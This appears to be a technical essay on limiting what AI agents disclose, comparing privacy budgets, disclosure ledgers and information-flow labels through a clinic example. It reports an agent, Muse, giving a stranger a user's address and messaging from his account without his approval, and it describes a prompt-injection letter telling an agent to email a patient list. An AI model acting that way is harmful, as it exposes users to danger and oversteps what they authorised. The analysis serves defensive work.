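Three draws are also very few for an assistant that Lopez may use for years. Reusing an earlier result would help, as it does in RootGuard. Lin and colleagues describe Profile-DP, which can store a noisy version of a user's profile and reuse it without drawing further on the privacy budget.

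### One budget for prompts and memory

An assistant that learns from its user can reveal the same fact in several ways. Lin and colleagues describe a user who can't attend evening appointments. This restriction appears in a record the assistant uses to write new instructions for itself, in another it uses to choose among drafts of them, and in its memory. An observer sees the final instructions, the assistant's conversation with an app, and the appointment it books.

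To write a draft, the assistant divides its past records into fixed groups and chooses each next token by a vote among the groups, much as the private retrieval systems did with patients' notes. It then makes a noisy choice among the finished drafts based on how well they perform on a separate set of records. Finally, it reads its memory twice through DP-MemView.

| Step | Private operations | ε for each | Total ε |
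|---|---|---|---|
| Writing four drafts | 32 | 0.025 | 0.80 |
| Choosing one draft | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reading memory | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| All steps | 35 | | 1.60 |

Only the votes have a δ, which totals 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ for 32 votes at 2 × 10⁻⁸ each. All the allowed votes count, including retries and votes for drafts that the assistant later rejects. Parallel composition can't reduce the total, because the restriction affects both sets of records as well as the memory. Together, everything the observer sees can shift the odds that the user has this restriction by a factor of about 5, apart from the allowance of δ.

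This calculation is for an assistant that Lin and colleagues did not build, and its total is low partly because the drafts are very short. Each vote produces at most one token, so 32 votes allow four drafts of eight tokens. At the same rate, four drafts of 100 tokens would bring the ε for writing alone to 10.

### When an action depends on the secret

The total of 1.60 covers the booking only if the assistant chooses the appointment using protected outputs and public information. Suppose two daytime slots and one evening slot are free, and the booking software looks up the restriction in the raw memory. It books a daytime slot if the restriction is there and the evening slot if it isn't. The probability of an evening booking is then 0 with the restriction and 1 without it, so the definition of (ε, δ)-privacy requires

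1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

Here δ must be at least 1, as it must when a retrieval system displays Lopez's note, so no guarantee remains even though the ledger still shows 1.60.

A less rigid rule hardly helps, because if the assistant never books an evening slot for a user who has the restriction, the same inequality caps the chance of an evening booking for a user without the restriction at δ, here less than one in a million. The assistant can stop booking evening slots for all users, as Lin and colleagues have it do in the version that keeps the guarantee. Otherwise, it must sometimes book an appointment the user can't attend or let the booking service learn about the restriction.

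Even if the booking stays the same, the bound can fail for an observer who sees more. If the assistant saves an extra memory entry only when the restriction exists, and the company hosting the memory can see that the entry was saved, δ again has to be at least 1 for an observer who also sees the host's logs.

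## The case for a disclosure budget counted in fields or bits

When the clinic's agent tells a surgeon about Maria Lopez's penicillin allergy, the letter has to name penicillin. An insurer needs the real procedure code, and a booking needs the real date. Adding noise would make these messages useless, but a recipient who collects enough of them has most of her file.

A disclosure budget keeps a running total, as a privacy budget does, but adds no noise to what is disclosed. The loop inside a privacy filter works just as well when it adds up fields or bits instead of epsilons. The clinic loses the guarantee of differential privacy but gains a limit that applies to exact values and ordinary text, and that can stop someone from assembling a file one harmless-looking piece at a time.

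AI tutors similarly need to limit what they disclose, since they should help with a problem without giving away the whole solution. *Leaks by Installments* (2026) describes a ledger that tracks how much of a solution a student has already received. In a simulation, students who asked for a worked solution to the same problem with different numbers always got the answer without the ledger, but only 10.6% of the time with the ledger. For students who split the request into parts, the rate fell only from 33.8% to 24.6%, partly because some could already do some steps themselves. Honest students still finished at least 94% of their problems. When the ledger reset each session, about a third of the split requests succeeded, however tight the cap on disclosure was.

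### Charging for each field

*PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that rely on a cloud model for planning. Suppose the clinic's agent uses such a model to plan Lopez's referral. The agent needs to disclose that there is a recent lab report, a medication list and an older scan, and that the letter depends on all three, but not their contents. Software at the clinic can carry out the plan and put the true values into the letter.

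PlanTwin therefore shows the planner an abstract description of each object, built from a fixed set of fields. Lopez's lab report might appear as "artifact 17", a document of the class "lab report" that is recent, restricted, contains tables and dates, and is usable for comparison. File names, quotations and exact values stay at the clinic. A local program, the gatekeeper, handles every step of the plan:

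1. The planner requests an operation on one or more objects, such as comparing two documents.
2. The gatekeeper checks that this operation is allowed for objects of that type.
3. For each object, it adds up the weights of the fields that the operation would newly disclose. If they would take the object's total past its cap, it refuses.
4. If the clinic's policy requires approval, it asks a person.
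5. It runs the operation on the real data, removes identifying details and exact values from the result, and sends the rest to the planner.
6. It adds the new weights to each object's total.

Sending the same field again uses none of the budget. Yu and colleagues set the weights by hand, based on how much they expected each field to help identify an object. The last column is explained below.

| Field | Weight w | e^w |
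|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Freshness | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Each tag for what it is usable for | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Sensitivity | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Each tag for what it contains | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Semantic class, such as "lab report" | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Each link to another object | 3.0 | 20.1 |

A refusal under this budget can reveal information, unlike a refusal from a privacy filter. Describing an object with many tags uses more of the budget than describing one with few, so the planner can learn from a refusal that the object has many tags.

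### How fast the look-alikes disappear

Yu and colleagues give the total a meaning by counting look-alikes, the objects that match everything the planner has seen so far. A field with b possible values splits the look-alikes into at most b groups. If the field's weight is at least ln b, they argue, disclosing it shrinks the set by a factor of e^w at most. After a total charge of B, a set that began with n objects would still have at least

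n · e^(−B)

members. With 1,000 objects, disclosing the kind and class of one of them costs 2.5 and leaves at least 82 look-alikes. Two content tags bring the total to 4.5 and leave at least 11. A link to another object brings it to 7.5, and the bound falls below one. A cap above 6.9 therefore promises nothing for a collection of this size.

The default weights don't meet the condition behind this bound. PlanTwin has six kinds of object, so the weight for kind would have to be at least ln 6, or 1.79, but it is 0.5. Freshness has three values, so its weight would have to be at least ln 3, or 1.10, which is more than twice its default.

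The proof also has a flaw that better weights can't fix. If 1,000 objects are split into six groups, the largest must have at least 167 members, but the target may be in a smaller group. If only one object is a password store, disclosing its kind identifies it, even though it should have at least 607 look-alikes according to the bound.

A weaker guarantee holds if the weights are large enough, because a budget of B then allows at most e^B different descriptions of an object. If the target is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 objects, the planner's average chance of picking it out is at most e^B/1,000, which is 2% for a budget of 3. Because this limit is an average, it protects a typical object but may not protect an unusual one.

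### What the tests of PlanTwin measured

Yu and colleagues tested PlanTwin on 60 invented tasks in ten areas, most of them software work. They scored each plan from 0 to 1 by how well its approved operations matched the expected ones.

| Cloud model | Plan quality with all data | Plan quality with PlanTwin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.808 |
| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.810 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.792 |
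| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.689 |

None of the passwords, keys or personal details in the files reached the cloud. Software that deletes recognisable personal details from text let through 16.5% of the sensitive items, and 88% of those in the coding tasks. The best small local model scored 0.567 without help from the cloud.

These results support abstract descriptions more than the budget. When Yu and colleagues raised or lowered the caps, still no sensitive items reached the cloud, because the fixed fields cannot hold a password.

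The budget is meant to stop the planner from working out which real object a description refers to. To measure this risk, Yu and colleagues gave an attacker a description and 15 candidate files. Random guessing succeeded 6.6% of the time. Knowing the object's kind raised the rate to 33.5%, adding its class raised it to 78.6%, and adding its content tags and sensitivity raised it to 94.1%. With 30 candidates, the attacker still identified the object from the full description more than 88% of the time.

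They ran this attack without the budget and report no result with it, so the 94.1% shows that some limit is needed, but not how well this one works. The test also shows that the default weights are too low. Kind has a weight of 0.5, so by the bound, disclosing it should leave at least nine of the 15 candidates and hold the attacker to about 11%, but the measured rate was about three times that. Any cap that lets the planner see both kind and class, which have a combined weight of 2.5, allows the attack that worked 78.6% of the time.

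The budget's drawbacks are better documented. Yu and colleagues ran 58 of the tasks in a row without resetting the totals, after dropping two that every method failed. The objects used up their budgets in all ten areas, and the gatekeeper excluded eight objects entirely. Overall plan quality hardly changed, from 0.773 to 0.767, but results varied widely by area. In coding, where many tasks used the same files, quality fell from 0.753 to 0.520. In security and document review it rose, perhaps because the planner could still see descriptions from earlier tasks. An agent's weekly work on Lopez's file would be more like the coding tasks.

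### Masking a conversation after the fact

People also disclose personal details to an agent gradually. Lopez might tell the clinic's assistant her name, then her town, then her diagnosis. If the assistant uses an outside language model, the software usually resends the whole conversation to that model with each new message. *CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) describes software that sits between the user and the outside model and keeps a score for the conversation.

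Each type of detail has a weight w, such as 0.3 for an employer, 0.5 for a location, 0.6 for a name, 0.85 for a medical condition and 0.9 for a date of birth. To reflect the danger of combinations, each weight grows by 30% for every other type already mentioned:

score = Σ w · (1 + 0.3 × number of other types).

Lopez's name alone scores 0.6. Adding her town raises the score to 1.1 × 1.3 = 1.43, and then adding her diagnosis raises it to 1.95 × 1.6 = 3.12. A second diagnosis would add nothing, because the score counts each type of detail only once.

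When the score reaches a threshold, 2.0 in the main test, CAMP replaces every detail in the conversation so far with an invented one and keeps the list of replacements private. It then sends the rewritten conversation to the model and changes the invented details in the reply back to the real ones. It never sends Social Security numbers or card numbers.

In four invented conversations of seven to ten turns, a tool that checks each message separately exposed between three and six types of detail, and Panjwani reports that CAMP exposed none. That count can't include the messages sent before the score reached the threshold, because CAMP forwards those unchanged. In one conversation, it didn't intervene until turn 5. Rewriting the history later doesn't remove anything from the outside company's logs. It may even help someone who reads them, since the same message would appear once with Lopez's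 real name and again with the invented one.

Masking every detail starting with the first message would avoid this and need no score. Panjwani delays masking so that the model can work with natural context, which matters because some details affect the answer. For example, CAMP replaces a salary with a different one in a realistic range, and a loan calculation using it would be wrong even after the real salary was restored in the text. The tests checked whether replies were coherent, not whether such results were correct.

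### Counting the possible outputs

Counting in bits gives the total a clear meaning, which hand-set weights do not. That meaning comes from quantitative information flow, a field that measures how much a program's output reveals about its secret inputs.

Suppose an observer thinks secret x has probability π(x), and the agent produces output y with probability C(x, y) when the secret is x. *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) defines the observer's chance of guessing the secret before and after seeing the output as

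V(before) = max over x of π(x),

V(after) = Σ over y of max over x of π(x) · C(x, y).

Since C(x, y) is a probability, no term in the sum can be larger than V(before). An output of m bits has at most 2^m possible values, so the sum has at most 2^m terms, and

V(after) ≤ 2^m · V(before).

A disclosure budget counted in fields or bits requires no noise and no assumptions about how the agent works. It holds even if an attacker controls the language model, as long as separate software enforces the limit on outputs. This is an advantage over a guarantee that depends on every procedure behaving as specified.

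The bound also covers guesses about part of the secret, such as one diagnosis in a file. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) describes the work of Issa and colleagues, who define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output can raise the chance of guessing any function of the secret. The maximal leakage of an m-bit output is at most m.

Each new output multiplies the number of possible combinations of outputs, so the bits add up, even if a recipient chooses each question after reading the last answer. Twenty yes-or-no answers have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible patterns. A recipient can therefore single out one record in a million by numbering the records in binary and asking for each digit in turn. In a clinic with 10,000 patients, 14 answers are enough.

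A limit on bits works well for replies from a short menu. If the agent can send an insurer only one of four standard answers, each message carries two bits, and a hijacked agent would need ten messages to leak a six-digit access code. A refusal counts as a fifth answer, and the timing of a reply can also carry information. The limit means little for free text, because a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries up to 15.6 bits. A 100-token email could therefore carry about 1,560 bits, enough for a fair part of Lopez's file.

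The bound also does not protect short secrets. An observer can guess a yes-or-no secret with a probability of at least one half, and a single disclosed bit can raise that probability to one. This is a serious gap for a clinic, where whether Lopez has HIV is such a secret. Differential privacy, by contrast, can limit what an observer learns about one bit.

The bound also holds only on average over outputs. Suppose a secret identifies one of 10,000 patients, and the observer asks whether the patient is Lopez. The one-bit answer raises the average chance of a correct guess from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, but if the answer is yes, the observer knows the patient's identity for certain.

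### Counting only what concerns the secret

An email about the clinic's opening hours uses as many bits as one of the same length about Lopez's blood test. Mutual information corrects for this by measuring how strongly an output depends on the secret. For a secret X and an output Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. If the output has nothing to do with the secret, p(x, y) equals p(x) · p(y) and the result is zero. If the output determines the secret, the result is the secret's full entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin and about 20 bits for a random six-digit code.

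The chain rule gives the total for two releases:

I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁).

The last term is what the second release adds for someone who has already seen the first. It can be much larger than what the second release reveals alone.

Suppose the agent encodes HIV status as A or B and tosses a coin to decide which letter means positive. It sends this key to a billing company and Lopez's code to an insurer. The key doesn't depend on Lopez's status, and her code is equally likely to be A or B whatever her status is, so each release alone has zero mutual information with it. But anyone who sees both releases knows her status. Cryptographers call this scheme a one-time pad, and it is perfectly secure as long as nobody has both parts.

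A ledger that measured each message alone would record zero for both. To record the true amount, it has to measure what Lopez's code discloses given the key, which requires knowing everything that the insurer and anyone it might talk to has already seen. Counting output length is cruder but safe here, since it counts one bit for each message. The composition theorems for differential privacy avoid the problem by requiring each release to be private whatever the earlier outputs were.

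### A working ledger in nats

A similar failure can happen by accident. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants in which a small model on the user's device reads a private document, while a large cloud model that is given only the question helps to write the answer. In one design, the cloud model proposes each word at random and the small model accepts or replaces it. The proposal has nothing to do with the document, and the chosen word alone might reveal very little. But the cloud receives both, and a replacement reveals that something in the document conflicted with the proposal. Yuan and colleagues prove that a ledger based only on the chosen words cannot bound what the cloud learns from the pair.

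In another common design, the small model writes drafts and the cloud model corrects them. Yuan and colleagues hid a six-digit code in private documents and asked for it in 48 sessions. In five sessions, the code reached the cloud in a draft that the cloud model then rejected. It never appeared in an answer, so a user who checked only the answers would have missed the leak.

Their own system, ADLER, sends the cloud only the question and the answer written so far. For each token, the device starts from the cloud model's probabilities and shifts them towards what the private document supports. The ledger subtracts the size of this shift from the answer's budget, measuring it as the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probabilities and a public version of the cloud's. Once an answer has used up its budget, the device stops consulting the document. The budget is in nats, which are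 based on natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The budget bounds the mutual information between the document and everything the cloud receives, and the budgets of several answers about one document add up.

The guarantee is weaker than the unit suggests. With a budget of 4 nats, the cloud's chance of guessing the six-digit code could still be as high as 34%. If the 4 nats instead limited the number of possible outputs, the chance would be at most 55 in a million. This is because mutual information is an average, with the same weakness as the mean privacy loss. A system that reveals the whole code about a third of the time and nothing otherwise discloses roughly 4 nats on average. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) objects to using mutual information for an adversary who sees only one output or a few. ADLER would need a budget of 0.006 nats to hold the chance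 of guessing the code to one in a thousand.

Useful answers can require far more disclosure. Yuan and colleagues gave ADLER 300 school maths problems and hid the numbers from the cloud model. With no limit on the ledger, a very small local model answered 83% correctly, compared with 41% by itself and 92% when the cloud model received everything. These answers used 72 nats on average. With a budget of 16 nats, accuracy was 2.4%, no better than the cloud model's accuracy without the numbers. Short answers about documents used fewer nats, and two-thirds needed 16 or less.

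Another approach to the maths problems used no budget. When the cloud model wrote a program and the device ran it on the real numbers, 69% of the answers were correct and the cloud received no information about the numbers. PlanTwin divides the work in much the same way. Where a task allows this, it may be better than disclosing a measured amount of information.

### Chains of agents

The clinic might pass a request through several agents, each with private information of its own. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, consider a chain of N agents in which agent i knows a secret Sᵢ and passes a message Oᵢ to the next. The secrets are independent, and each agent learns about earlier secrets only from the message it receives. If each message has mutual information of at most εᵢ with its own agent's secret, they prove that

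I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σ 2^(N−i) · εᵢ.

Here ε is mutual information, not the ε of differential privacy. For five agents limited to 0.1 bits each, the bound is 3.1 bits. Asif and Amiri conclude that leaks grow exponentially along a chain and that the earliest agents matter most.

Their assumptions support a much smaller bound. By the chain rule, the final message's total leakage is what it reveals about the last agent's secret, at most ε_N, plus what it reveals about the earlier secrets to someone who knows the last one. The second amount can't exceed what the previous message revealed about those secrets, because the last agent had no other source. Repeating this step back to the start of the chain gives

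I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σ εᵢ,

or 0.5 bits in the example. Under these assumptions, the limits for separate agents simply add, and the doubling comes from the way Asif and Amiri arranged their proof.

Both bounds apply only to someone who sees the final message and none of the others. Suppose one agent passes on a random key and the next uses it to encrypt its secret. Every εᵢ is zero, and so is the bound, but a company that hosts both agents can read the secret.

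Asif and Amiri also trained chains of two to five small models on medical and financial questions, with and without a penalty for mutual information between each agent's output and its secret. For one 7-billion-parameter model on the medical questions, the average estimated mutual information per agent rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. With the penalty, it rose from 0.06 to 0.14. In the five-agent chain, the penalty raised the rate at which an attacker failed to infer the secrets from 21% to 70%, and lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 87% to 81%.

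The penalty clearly helps, but the rise with depth doesn't confirm exponential growth. The figures measure what each agent reveals about its own secret, an amount the theorem treats as fixed, rather than what the final message reveals about all the agents' secrets. They are also estimates from a small neural network trained to detect dependence between outputs and secrets. Any dependence the network misses lowers the estimate, so the clinic could not safely deduct that figure from a budget.

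## The case for controlling where data goes instead of how much

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new AI agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a buyer he didn't know was standing outside his house late at night. In *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Grantham-Philips (2026) reported for the Associated Press that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted an offer, given the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

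No reasonable cap on the quantity of information would have stopped the message with the address. Picking out one address among a million homes takes about 20 bits, while a harmless 100-token description of the keyboard could carry up to 1,560 bits. A score like the one in Panjwani's CAMP would also have let the address through, because a location alone scores far below the threshold. The harm came from a single disclosure, so tracking a total across disclosures would not have helped.

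Robb had entered his address in his Marketplace profile for pickups, and he would presumably have given it to a buyer whose offer he had accepted. But he had not agreed to this deal with this person, and he had expected Muse to check with him first. Advocates of controlling where data goes conclude that a clinic should decide who may receive which facts, and on what terms, and have software enforce the decision.

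### The same fact, sent to two people

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, fits Robb's case. Under this theory, a disclosure is proper when it follows the norms of its context. Five parameters describe a disclosure: the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which the information passes. Suppose Maria Lopez has epilepsy, and the clinic's agent mentions it in two messages.

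| Parameter | Letter to the anaesthetist | Reply to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic's agent | The clinic's agent |
| Person concerned | Maria Lopez | Maria Lopez |
| Type of information | Her epilepsy diagnosis | Her epilepsy diagnosis |
| Recipient | The anaesthetist for her operation | Her employer, who is checking a sick note |
| Terms | In confidence, for her treatment | Without her consent, to manage her absence |

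Only the letter is proper, but a ledger that counts fields or bits would deduct the same amount for the letter and the reply. If it counted each fact only once, as PlanTwin's does, it would deduct nothing for the reply after the letter had gone out. The same reply could also become proper through a change in terms alone, for example if Lopez asked the clinic to tell her employer so that her colleagues would know what to do during a seizure.

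If the clinic kept a separate budget for each recipient, setting the employer's at zero would simply ban disclosing anything to the employer. Any larger budget would let the employer learn the diagnosis if disclosing it fit within that budget.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveys research on privacy in agents that work with data. Some researchers train or instruct the model itself to judge whether a disclosure suits its context, but in tests based on contextual integrity, agents still frequently share accurate data inappropriately. Lahjouji and Colaco consider it more trustworthy to enforce rules in software outside the model, because those rules hold even when the model behaves badly.

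### Labels that travel with the data

Computer scientists have studied information-flow control, a way of enforcing such rules, since the 1970s. Ordinary access control determines whether the agent may open Lopez's file, while information-flow control also tracks what happens to the contents afterwards. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind from Microsoft.

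One useful kind of label is a list of the people who may read a piece of data. If the agent has read sources with reader lists R₁ to Rₙ, anything it writes afterwards may go only to people in

R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ,

that is, to people on every list. Suppose Lopez's file may go to Lopez, her doctor and the anaesthetist, and the staff rota may go to the doctor, the anaesthetist and the clinic's manager. A message based on both may go only to the doctor and the anaesthetist. When the employer writes to ask about the sick note, the process runs like this:

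1. The agent opens Lopez's file, which comes with its reader list.
2. Software outside the model narrows the label of the agent's context, meaning everything the model has read so far, to people on that list.
3. The model proposes to email the employer.
4. Before the email tool runs, the software checks the recipient against the label of the context and the labels of the data in the message.
5. The employer is not on the list, so the software blocks the email or asks a member of staff to decide.

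This check ignores the length and wording of the message, so the employer gains nothing by splitting one question into twenty harmless-looking ones. Encryption doesn't defeat it either. In the earlier one-time pad example, Lopez's encoded HIV status comes from her file and keeps its label, so an insurer not on the list never receives it.

FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted to defend against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in text it will read. A letter from outside the clinic might contain a line telling the agent to email the patient list to a stranger. With the right policy, the software blocks consequential actions, such as emailing an outside address, while untrusted text is in the context, so the email isn't sent even if the model follows the instruction.

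### What current systems guarantee

A single confidential file can restrict everything the agent does for the rest of a task. To avoid this, FIDES can store a tool's result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can then use the email tool to send the contents to the anaesthetist without reading them.

This is enough when the agent's steps don't depend on the data. If the agent has to book a follow-up only when a test result is abnormal, something must read the result. FIDES gives the variable to a separate "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can answer only in a fixed format, such as yes or no. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, also separates planning from reading. It takes the agent's steps from a trusted plan, so text that arrives later can't redirect them. But *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that CaMeL doesn't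 check data flow unless someone supplies policies.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack when it had suitable policies. Without policy checks, all the designs that Costa and colleagues compared, including FIDES, allowed practical attacks. The protection need not make an agent less useful. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same policies.

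Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which is narrower than complete secrecy. It covers data that the agent copies or computes into a message, but not everything that someone could infer from the agent's choice of actions. They also assume that the user's messages, the models and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

The labels also have to be right. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the software treats a data source as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. At a clinic, forgetting to label the laboratory's system could let an agent disclose every test result. *APPA* (2026) proposes a safer way to handle missing labels. Its software keeps a list of sources whose labels are unknown,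 and a check passes only if it would still pass once those labels were filled in.

The released version of FIDES has three levels of confidentiality, and each tool can have a maximum level. An email tool allowed to carry private data could therefore send Lopez's diagnosis to her employer as easily as to her anaesthetist, unless the clinic added another rule. Reader lists distinguish the two recipients, but they don't record the terms of a disclosure. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) partly addresses this by adding checks on who owns a record and whether that person has consented.

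A label could not have protected Robb from a rule he had misunderstood. Muse already had controls on its behaviour, and Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* describes a separate system, Sentinel, that controls its internet access and sensitive actions. But Robb had given Muse an "always allow" permission when he first connected it to his Marketplace profile, and he later learned that this was why it could share his address. In effect, the address had a label that listed every buyer as a reader. A label limited to buyers whose offers Robb had personally accepted would have stopped the message. The case is strong evidence against relying on a cap, but weaker evidence that people will write good rules about where their data goes.

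### Nine controls compared

Lahjouji and Colaco compare information-flow control with eight other ways of protecting privacy in agents, and rate how far each has developed.

| Control | What it does | Maturity for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Limits which records the agent can open | Mature |
| Information-flow control | Tracks labelled data and blocks improper flows | Emerging |
| Runtime enforcement | Checks each action against a policy | Emerging |
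| Transformation | Removes, replaces or generalises sensitive details | Mature |
| Differential privacy | Bounds what statistics reveal about one person | Emerging |
| Confidential retrieval | Hides queries and documents from whoever runs the servers | Emerging |
| Contextual reasoning | Has the model judge what is appropriate to share | Emerging |
| Human oversight | Has a person approve important actions or negotiate trade-offs | Early |
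| Auditing | Records what the agent accessed and sent | Mature |

Lahjouji and Colaco match privacy controls to six kinds of privacy failure. Many of the controls help when an agent states sensitive data outright or breaks a policy. Very few help with compositional leakage, where several acceptable releases together reveal something that none of them reveals alone, or with inference over a session. They find that only information-flow control covers both, and they recommend it to anyone who can add just one advanced control, because it follows the whole path of the data, including queries, tool calls and messages between agents that the user never sees.

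This judgement is based on published work, not a test, and it holds more clearly for some combinations than for others. If one of the clinic's agents holds Lopez's visit dates and another holds the names of the departments she visited, a message that combines the two inherits both labels. The software can then block that message from going to an insurer, even if the insurer may receive either fact alone.

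But the insurer might combine the messages it receives. Suppose it may receive the date of each visit so that it can pay the bills. Three visits a week, month after month, suggest dialysis, although no message mentions Lopez's kidneys. Every message passes the check because the insurer is on the reader list for dates. By Lahjouji and Colaco's own definition, every release in a compositional leak can comply with the policy, so checking labels one message at a time can't be enough. The software also needs rules about what it has already sent. *APPA* keeps an append-only log of past events alongside its labels, and that log could support such rules.

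### When hardly anything may leave

A more basic objection from people who favour budgets is that labels tend to spread until the agent can say very little to anyone outside. Suppose the agent reads Lopez's file and then the file of another patient, Mr Chen. Each patient may read only their own file. Only clinic staff may read both, so the agent can no longer write to either patient, even to confirm an appointment.

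An ordinary program can often keep data with different labels apart, because software can track which variables go into each calculation. This is much harder with a language model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that one can currently assume only that all the labels on a model's input apply to its output. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that the label on an agent's context "can quickly become too restrictive".

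The clinic can reduce the problem by starting a fresh context for each patient or by keeping files in variables. Researchers have also tried to identify which inputs influenced an output. One method, which *Agent libOS* (2026) summarises, finds the influential inputs and has the model write the output again using only those. If Chen's file had no influence on the message to Lopez, the new message doesn't carry his label. *GIF* (2026) instead estimates how strongly each labelled token in the context affected the text that followed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly proposes "soft" labels that record how much information an output carries about each labelled input, so the system has to measure an amount again.

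None of these methods helps when the output actually depends on confidential data and a new recipient needs that output, so somebody has to allow an exception. For example, a pharmacy outside the clinic might need to know whether Lopez's kidneys can tolerate a drug, even though it isn't allowed to see her test results.

### Declassifying, and counting again

Declassification means deliberately removing or loosening a confidentiality label so that particular information can leave. In FIDES, what a policy declassifies can depend on the type of data. The clinic might let a yes-or-no answer out but still protect the test result behind it.

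Each yes-or-no answer the agent gives complies with the rule, but 14 of them are enough to single out one of the clinic's patients. As with the noisy counts, limiting each release doesn't limit how much the agent discloses in total.

Other methods of declassification share the problem. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* has a separate language model compare each proposed output with the protected records and approve it only if the two are unrelated in meaning. This model is not given the agent's earlier outputs. It might approve every low-sugar dinner in the earlier example, since a single recipe has no obvious connection with diabetes. The system's confidentiality theorem also assumes that the model's decisions are correct, which nobody can guarantee.

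A numerical threshold does not limit total disclosure if it applies to each output separately. *GIF* describes a design that blocks an output when the estimated flow from confidential data is too large. If the system keeps no running total, a recipient could collect any number of outputs that are each just below the threshold.

Human approval helps with rare exceptions. Microsoft's version of FIDES can turn a blocked action into a request that a person accepts or rejects. But Costa and colleagues warn that people who receive many requests suffer from confirmation fatigue. A tired receptionist may approve the fifteenth question about Lopez as readily as the first, and permanent permissions like Robb's remove the request.

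### Labels with a quota

The obvious remedy is to use labels for most flows and put a quota on the exceptions. Published agent designs don't seem to include a running quota on declassification, but some contain parts of one. In *Agent libOS*, an approval covers one exact message to one recipient, and the agent can use it only once. The clinic would only need to count these approvals. The log in *APPA* could hold the total, and because all the agents working on a task share that log, they couldn't each start counting from zero.

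Some budget systems already contain something like labels, such as PlanTwin's rules on permitted operations and DP-MemView's lists of revealing memory positions.

A simple quota might limit the pharmacy to five declassified yes-or-no answers about each patient. Five answers have 32 possible patterns, so they can multiply the pharmacy's average chance of guessing any fact in Lopez's file by at most 32. The quota would protect a six-digit code quite well, but the pharmacy could still learn five separate diagnoses.

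A privacy filter could declassify statistics. A count computed from 10,000 patients' files would inherit all their labels, and probably nobody outside the clinic would be on every reader list. The software could remove the labels after the filter had deducted the count's ε from the privacy budget and the Laplace mechanism had added noise. Exact facts, such as the epilepsy diagnosis in the anaesthetist's letter, would stay under the ordinary label rules.

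It is difficult to say what such a mixture guarantees as a whole, and Lahjouji and Colaco call this the most important technical gap in the field. An agent may query a database, save the result to its memory and send a message to another agent, with a different protection at each step. Losses from differential privacy can be added together, but no framework combines them with access rules and protected retrieval into one guarantee for the whole task. The clinic could state an ε for its statistics and a list of permitted readers for its letters, but not a single limit on what the two together reveal about Lopez.

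## Whether harmless disclosures add up in practice

A running quota on an agent's disclosures is worthwhile if harmless releases often combine into harmful ones. If most harm comes from single bad disclosures, like the message that sent a stranger to Robb's house, the clinic would do better to check each release. Harmless releases do add up in some settings. Attackers used accumulated releases to estimate medical values more closely in RootGuard's reconstruction test and to match descriptions to files in PlanTwin's. Evidence about agents that write ordinary text is harder to interpret, because leaks can increase with use for two reasons.

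One reason is compositional leakage, as when an insurer works out from months of visit dates that Maria Lopez is on dialysis. The other is that an agent that sometimes makes mistakes will make one sooner or later. If it has a 1% chance of a bad disclosure in each task, the chance of at least one in n independent tasks is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^n,

which is 39.5% for 50 tasks, although no release has combined with any other.

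A cumulative cap lowers this figure only by ending the agent's work early. Stopping after 25 tasks would bring it down to 22%. Halving the error rate would do the same, and the agent could still finish all 50 tasks.

### Mistakes that recur

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured how leaks build up as an assistant with a long memory does more tasks. It used ten invented people with an average of 147 facts each. For every task, such as writing to a landlord or a loan officer, the model received all of one person's facts. GPT-5, also one of the models tested, labelled which facts each task needed and which would be inappropriate to share. A model's score was the proportion of facts it revealed in at least one task where it shouldn't have.

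For GPT-5, this proportion rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the model ran each prompt five times. With five runs, the other models ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o was more cautious than GPT-5, but it also shared fewer of the facts that the tasks needed (44%, compared with 57%).

These are repeated chances to make the same mistake, because the model starts each task afresh and an earlier disclosure can't affect a later one. The judge, another language model, counts a fact only if a message states its whole value, so it would miss anything a reader could work out from several messages. Mireshghallah and colleagues themselves describe the measure with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a fact leaks in one attempt and n is the number of attempts.

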